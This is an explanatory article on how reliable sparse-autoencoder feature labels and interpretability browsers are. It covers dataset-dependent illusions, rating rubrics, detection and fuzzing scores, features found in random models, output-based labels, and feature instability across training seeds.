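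Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute part of the illusion to annotator error and the rest to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from different datasets are in different regions of the activation space, and within each region, similar sentences are close together. As a simplified picture, suppose each sentence is a point on a plane, and the unit's activation depends only on how far right the point is. Quora questions are along the bottom and sentences from novels along the top. If questions about songs happen to be at the right-hand end of the bottom strip, they will be Quora's top examples. The novels' top examples will be the sentences at the right-hand end of the top strip. Each list has a theme because its sentences are neighbours, although horizontal position may have nothing to do with either theme.

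Some patterns did carry over between datasets. In the novels, for 27% of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common as the unit's activation rose. About 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia datasets, about twice the share expected if the two datasets were unrelated.

The units in this study were entries in a list of 768 numbers that BERT computes for a whole sentence. They are closer to single entries of the residual stream than to the features on Neuronpedia, which are inactive on most text. The illusion may therefore be weaker for features, but the study didn't test any. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets. A browser could help readers do this by listing the top examples from each dataset separately. Showing examples from different activation intervals doesn't solve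 the problem, because all the examples come from one body of text.

### What the human ratings covered

Activation intervals help show what a unit does when it is weakly active, which strong examples can hide. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that Anthropic still named its 2024 features after their top examples. It suggests printing each interval's share of the activations next to its heading, as in "Subsample Interval 2 (0.4% of activations)". A reader would then know how rare the top examples are without estimating it from a histogram. The page would also need to explain that a strong activation usually affects the output more than a weak one.

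The best evidence that a typical feature makes sense across its range is still Anthropic's blind rating from 2023, in which the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The rater first formed an interpretation from the promoted tokens and from examples at all strengths, then awarded points for each activation interval:

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| His confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
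| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens didn't fit, whether their weights were clearly separate from the others | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation was | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15, because a feature with full marks for its promoted tokens can't also get the point in the fourth row.

If the rater followed these instructions literally, only the five points for highlighted tokens depended on the interval. A weak interval could still have scored 9 when none of its tokens fitted the interpretation, and the team considered a score of 8 quite interpretable. A score of 12 is better evidence because it requires at least three of those five points.

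The sample was also small, covering an average of about 2.5 of the 11 intervals for each feature or neuron, and the rater had helped write the rubric. The researchers excluded the roughly 11% of A/1's features that never or almost never activated, so the median doesn't apply to them.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their features probably aren't completely monosemantic and may have other meanings at weak activations, where their interpretations fitted less well. A reader who looks only at the first few rows of examples therefore sees the interpretation where it works best.

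### Labels that miss cases

A label's scope depends on which examples the labelling model sees. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that the strongest examples often lead to concise, specific labels that don't fit the rest of the feature's activations. Examples from every tenth of the activation range cover more cases, but the resulting label can be too broad to mean much. Neuronpedia's recipes rely on strong activations, so its labels are more likely to be too specific.

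Paulo and colleagues use detection scoring to measure how much a label misses, which takes less compute than OpenAI's simulation method. A language model reads the label and several whole passages, only some of which activate the feature, and has to identify those that do.

The following example is made up, but the feature resembles one that Paulo and colleagues use as an illustration. The label is "verbs for going back":

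| Passage | Is the feature active? | Answer based on the label |
|---|---|---|
| The army had to retreat | Yes | Yes |
| She will return on Monday | Yes | Yes |
| Let's circle back to this | Yes | Yes |
| The term "regression" | Yes | No |
| He went back to sleep | No | Yes |
| Frozen pizzas and snacks | No | No |
| A baritone sang | No | No |
| In first and second grade | No | No |

Six of the eight answers are right, so the label scores 0.75 if the score is the share of correct answers. The label "words for going back or reverting" would also cover "regression" and score 0.88. The label "military retreats" would miss three of the four active passages and score 0.63. If the test had used only the strongest examples, and these were all about armies, "military retreats" could have scored perfectly.

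Labels that are too broad are harder to catch, as with simulation. In the table, "He went back to sleep" is the only inactive passage that comes close to the label. If an unrelated sentence replaced it, the broader label "verbs of movement" would score as well as "verbs for going back".

A related test called fuzzing measures how well a label predicts whether the feature activates on particular marked tokens. It helps to have both scores, because a label that names the right token but not its context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. An example would be the label "the word 'the'" for a feature that activates on "the" only in physics papers.

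Both tests use existing text. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues instead had Gemini 1.5 Pro read each label and write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. They took the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the label passed if the average was higher for the sentences that should activate it.

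For Gemma 2 features from the residual stream, labels based on both activating passages and promoted tokens passed about 67% of the time, which isn't high for such a lenient test. If a feature has an activation of 6 on one of the five matching sentences and zero on the other nine sentences, its average is 1.2 on the matching sentences and 0 on the rest, so the label passes even though the feature was inactive on four of the matching sentences. A label may fail because the feature was inactive on all ten sentences. The sensitivity test by Tian, Tian and Hu is stricter because it measures how reliably a feature activates.

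*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows more than one description for a unit with several meanings. Showing these descriptions on a feature page would at least stop a reader from assuming that the first one covers everything.

### Features from a model that has learned nothing

A label can also be accurate but reveal little about the model. Language has structure of its own, and a sparse autoencoder might find some of it even in the activations of an untrained network.

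As a test, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained transformer, which kept the same weights but removed the structure the model had learned. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them.

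Human raters favoured the trained model's features, but the shuffled model's labels had a higher median automatic score because it had more single-token features, which are very easy to describe. These features responded to the same token even when weakly active, so sampling across activation intervals would make them look especially consistent. Among features not limited to a single token, the trained model's scored higher.

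When Claude used feature labels to pick out promoted tokens, it scored 74% for the trained model but did no better than guessing for the shuffled model. This also explains part of the difference in the human ratings, because a perfect single-token feature could score at most 11 out of 14 if its promoted tokens made no sense.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in another they used Pythia's weights from before training. They trained a dictionary on each version, sampled 100 features from each, and had Llama 3.1 70B label the features and do the fuzzing test.

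In many settings, the random and trained models had similar scores. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, which removed even the word's identity. The smallest trained model still scored higher than its random counterpart, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Heap and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
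| Model | One layer | Pythia, up to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Random version | Trained weights in shuffled order | New random weights, or the weights before training |
| Dictionary | ReLU, trained on MLP activations | Mostly TopK, trained on the residual stream |
| Automatic scores | Higher median for the random version | Similar in many settings |
| What separated the models | Human ratings and promoted tokens | How many different tokens activate a feature in later layers |

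Both studies found that automatic scores can't reliably distinguish a trained model from a random one, and both found simpler features in the random models. Heap and colleagues write that automatic scores did distinguish the two in the 2023 work, but Anthropic's appendix reports that these scores favoured the random model. Human ratings and the promoted tokens favoured the trained one.

To measure how simple a feature is, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens:

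$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that responds only to "nature" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers contain more abstract features. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

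One possible reason why random models have readable features is that a random layer can preserve the structure of its input. If the input is a sum of a few word-related features, we can write it as $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $\mathbf{z}$ holds their activations. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder may be able to find them again. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

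Their result is about average scores, and they accept that some features in the dictionaries of trained models clearly come from what the model has learned. But a neat label with a high score isn't enough to show that a particular feature is one of these. A reader should check whether all the examples highlight the same token, and whether the promoted tokens are a plausible continuation.

### Labels for what a feature does

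Anthropic's 2023 browser showed the tokens each feature promotes, but its labels and scores were mainly about what activates a feature. One commenter in an online discussion of the browser objected that this could be backwards. In a one-layer model, a feature's direction has an almost fixed effect on the logits, while its relation to the text is far more complicated. It may be simpler to treat the feature as a particular change to the next-token prediction, and the text as the situations where that change happens to be useful.

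The commenter's example was A/1/1078, which Claude described as firing on "the", especially in writing about materials science. The feature promotes " magnetic", " coupling", "electron" and " scattering", and "the" is one of the most common words before such terms in materials-science papers, so the feature may help predict those terms rather than detect "the". It also seems to activate sometimes on " each" and " with" in similar contexts, which fits this reading better than the label does.

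Bricken and colleagues suggest why a model might use a feature as narrow as "the" in physics papers. Suppose the model instead had one feature for "the" that added 2 to the logit of every noun, and another for physics that added 2 to the logit of every physics word. Together they would add 4 to "electron", but they would also add 2 each to "dog" and "scatters", which are unlikely to follow "the" in a physics paper. A single feature for "the" in physics can promote "electron" without promoting the other two.

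The commenter acknowledged that in deeper models, features can't simply be changes to the logits. Even in those models, some features are much easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. The feature's detection score was only 0.6, so a reader who filtered out low scores might never see it.

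Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of writing labels from a feature's effects on the model's output. One gives the labelling model the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights, which takes one matrix multiplication per feature. The other sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most on average. The research group EleutherAI has also tried prompting the labelling model to list the tokens a feature promotes before writing a label.

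Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether labels describe a feature's effects. They amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A second language model had to pick the set of texts that matched the label. The labels based on examples were the ones already available online, including Neuronpedia's, so the results apply directly to what visitors to that site see.

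| Basis of the label | Correct choices (Gemma 2, residual stream) |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 49% |
| Logit weights | 57% |
| Effects of amplifying the feature | 55% |
| Guessing | 33% |

All three results are modest. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right texts, it recognised them about 24% of the time from labels based on examples and 35% from labels based on logit weights. The comparison also favours labels based on outputs, because they draw on the tokens that are likely to appear in the amplified texts. On the test with newly written sentences, labels based on examples usually did better than either output-based method, as one would expect.

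Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best overall results on both tests. In the researchers' main example, a feature activates on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither description is right alone, because the feature seems to represent phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Labels based on outputs can also help fill a page that would otherwise be empty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens promoted by some Gemma 2 features that had seemed dead to help find text that activates them.

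### A different seed, a different dictionary

A link to a Neuronpedia page leads to a feature in one particular dictionary, and another training run may not produce that feature.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder to a feature in the other, choosing the matches that gave the highest average similarity.

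Matching each feature in turn to its nearest unmatched neighbour doesn't always give the highest average similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.85 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives an average of 0.825.

Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared between two dictionaries if both the direction it reads and the direction it writes matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared in dictionaries of about 32,000 features for one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

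A feature can have a good page without appearing in other dictionaries. One unmatched feature, labeled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary was labeled as characters inside longer words and scored 0.56. On average, features shared by more dictionaries scored better, but many found in only one also scored well. A search that finds no page for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since another training run might have produced a feature for it.

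Results from the 2023 browser looked more encouraging, since a typical feature in A/1 had a close counterpart in B/1. That comparison matched features by their activations rather than their directions, and it let several features share the same counterpart. The dictionaries were also smaller and used ReLU encoders, both of which make features more stable. Overlap is lower with TopK encoders, which OpenAI used for its 2024 viewer and which many later dictionaries also use.

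Similar features in different layers aren't necessarily independent confirmation. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the dictionaries in its Gemma 2 collection started from the same random seed, which may explain some of the resemblance between pages for neighbouring layers.

Retraining may also change the individual features without changing what they represent together. Suppose one dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). No feature in the first has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so none counts as shared. But each set can describe every point in the same three-dimensional space.

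*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real dictionaries, features that fail to recur across runs often belong to a small group of dimensions that does recur, and each run divides that group differently. It also reports that the stable features account for most of a dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text.

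This makes the low overlap less worrying for someone studying the model's main behaviour, but it still matters just as much to someone citing a single page. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate, for each feature, the probability that a similar one would appear in another training run. A browser could show that probability next to the activation density, though calculating it would require several dictionaries for the same layer.
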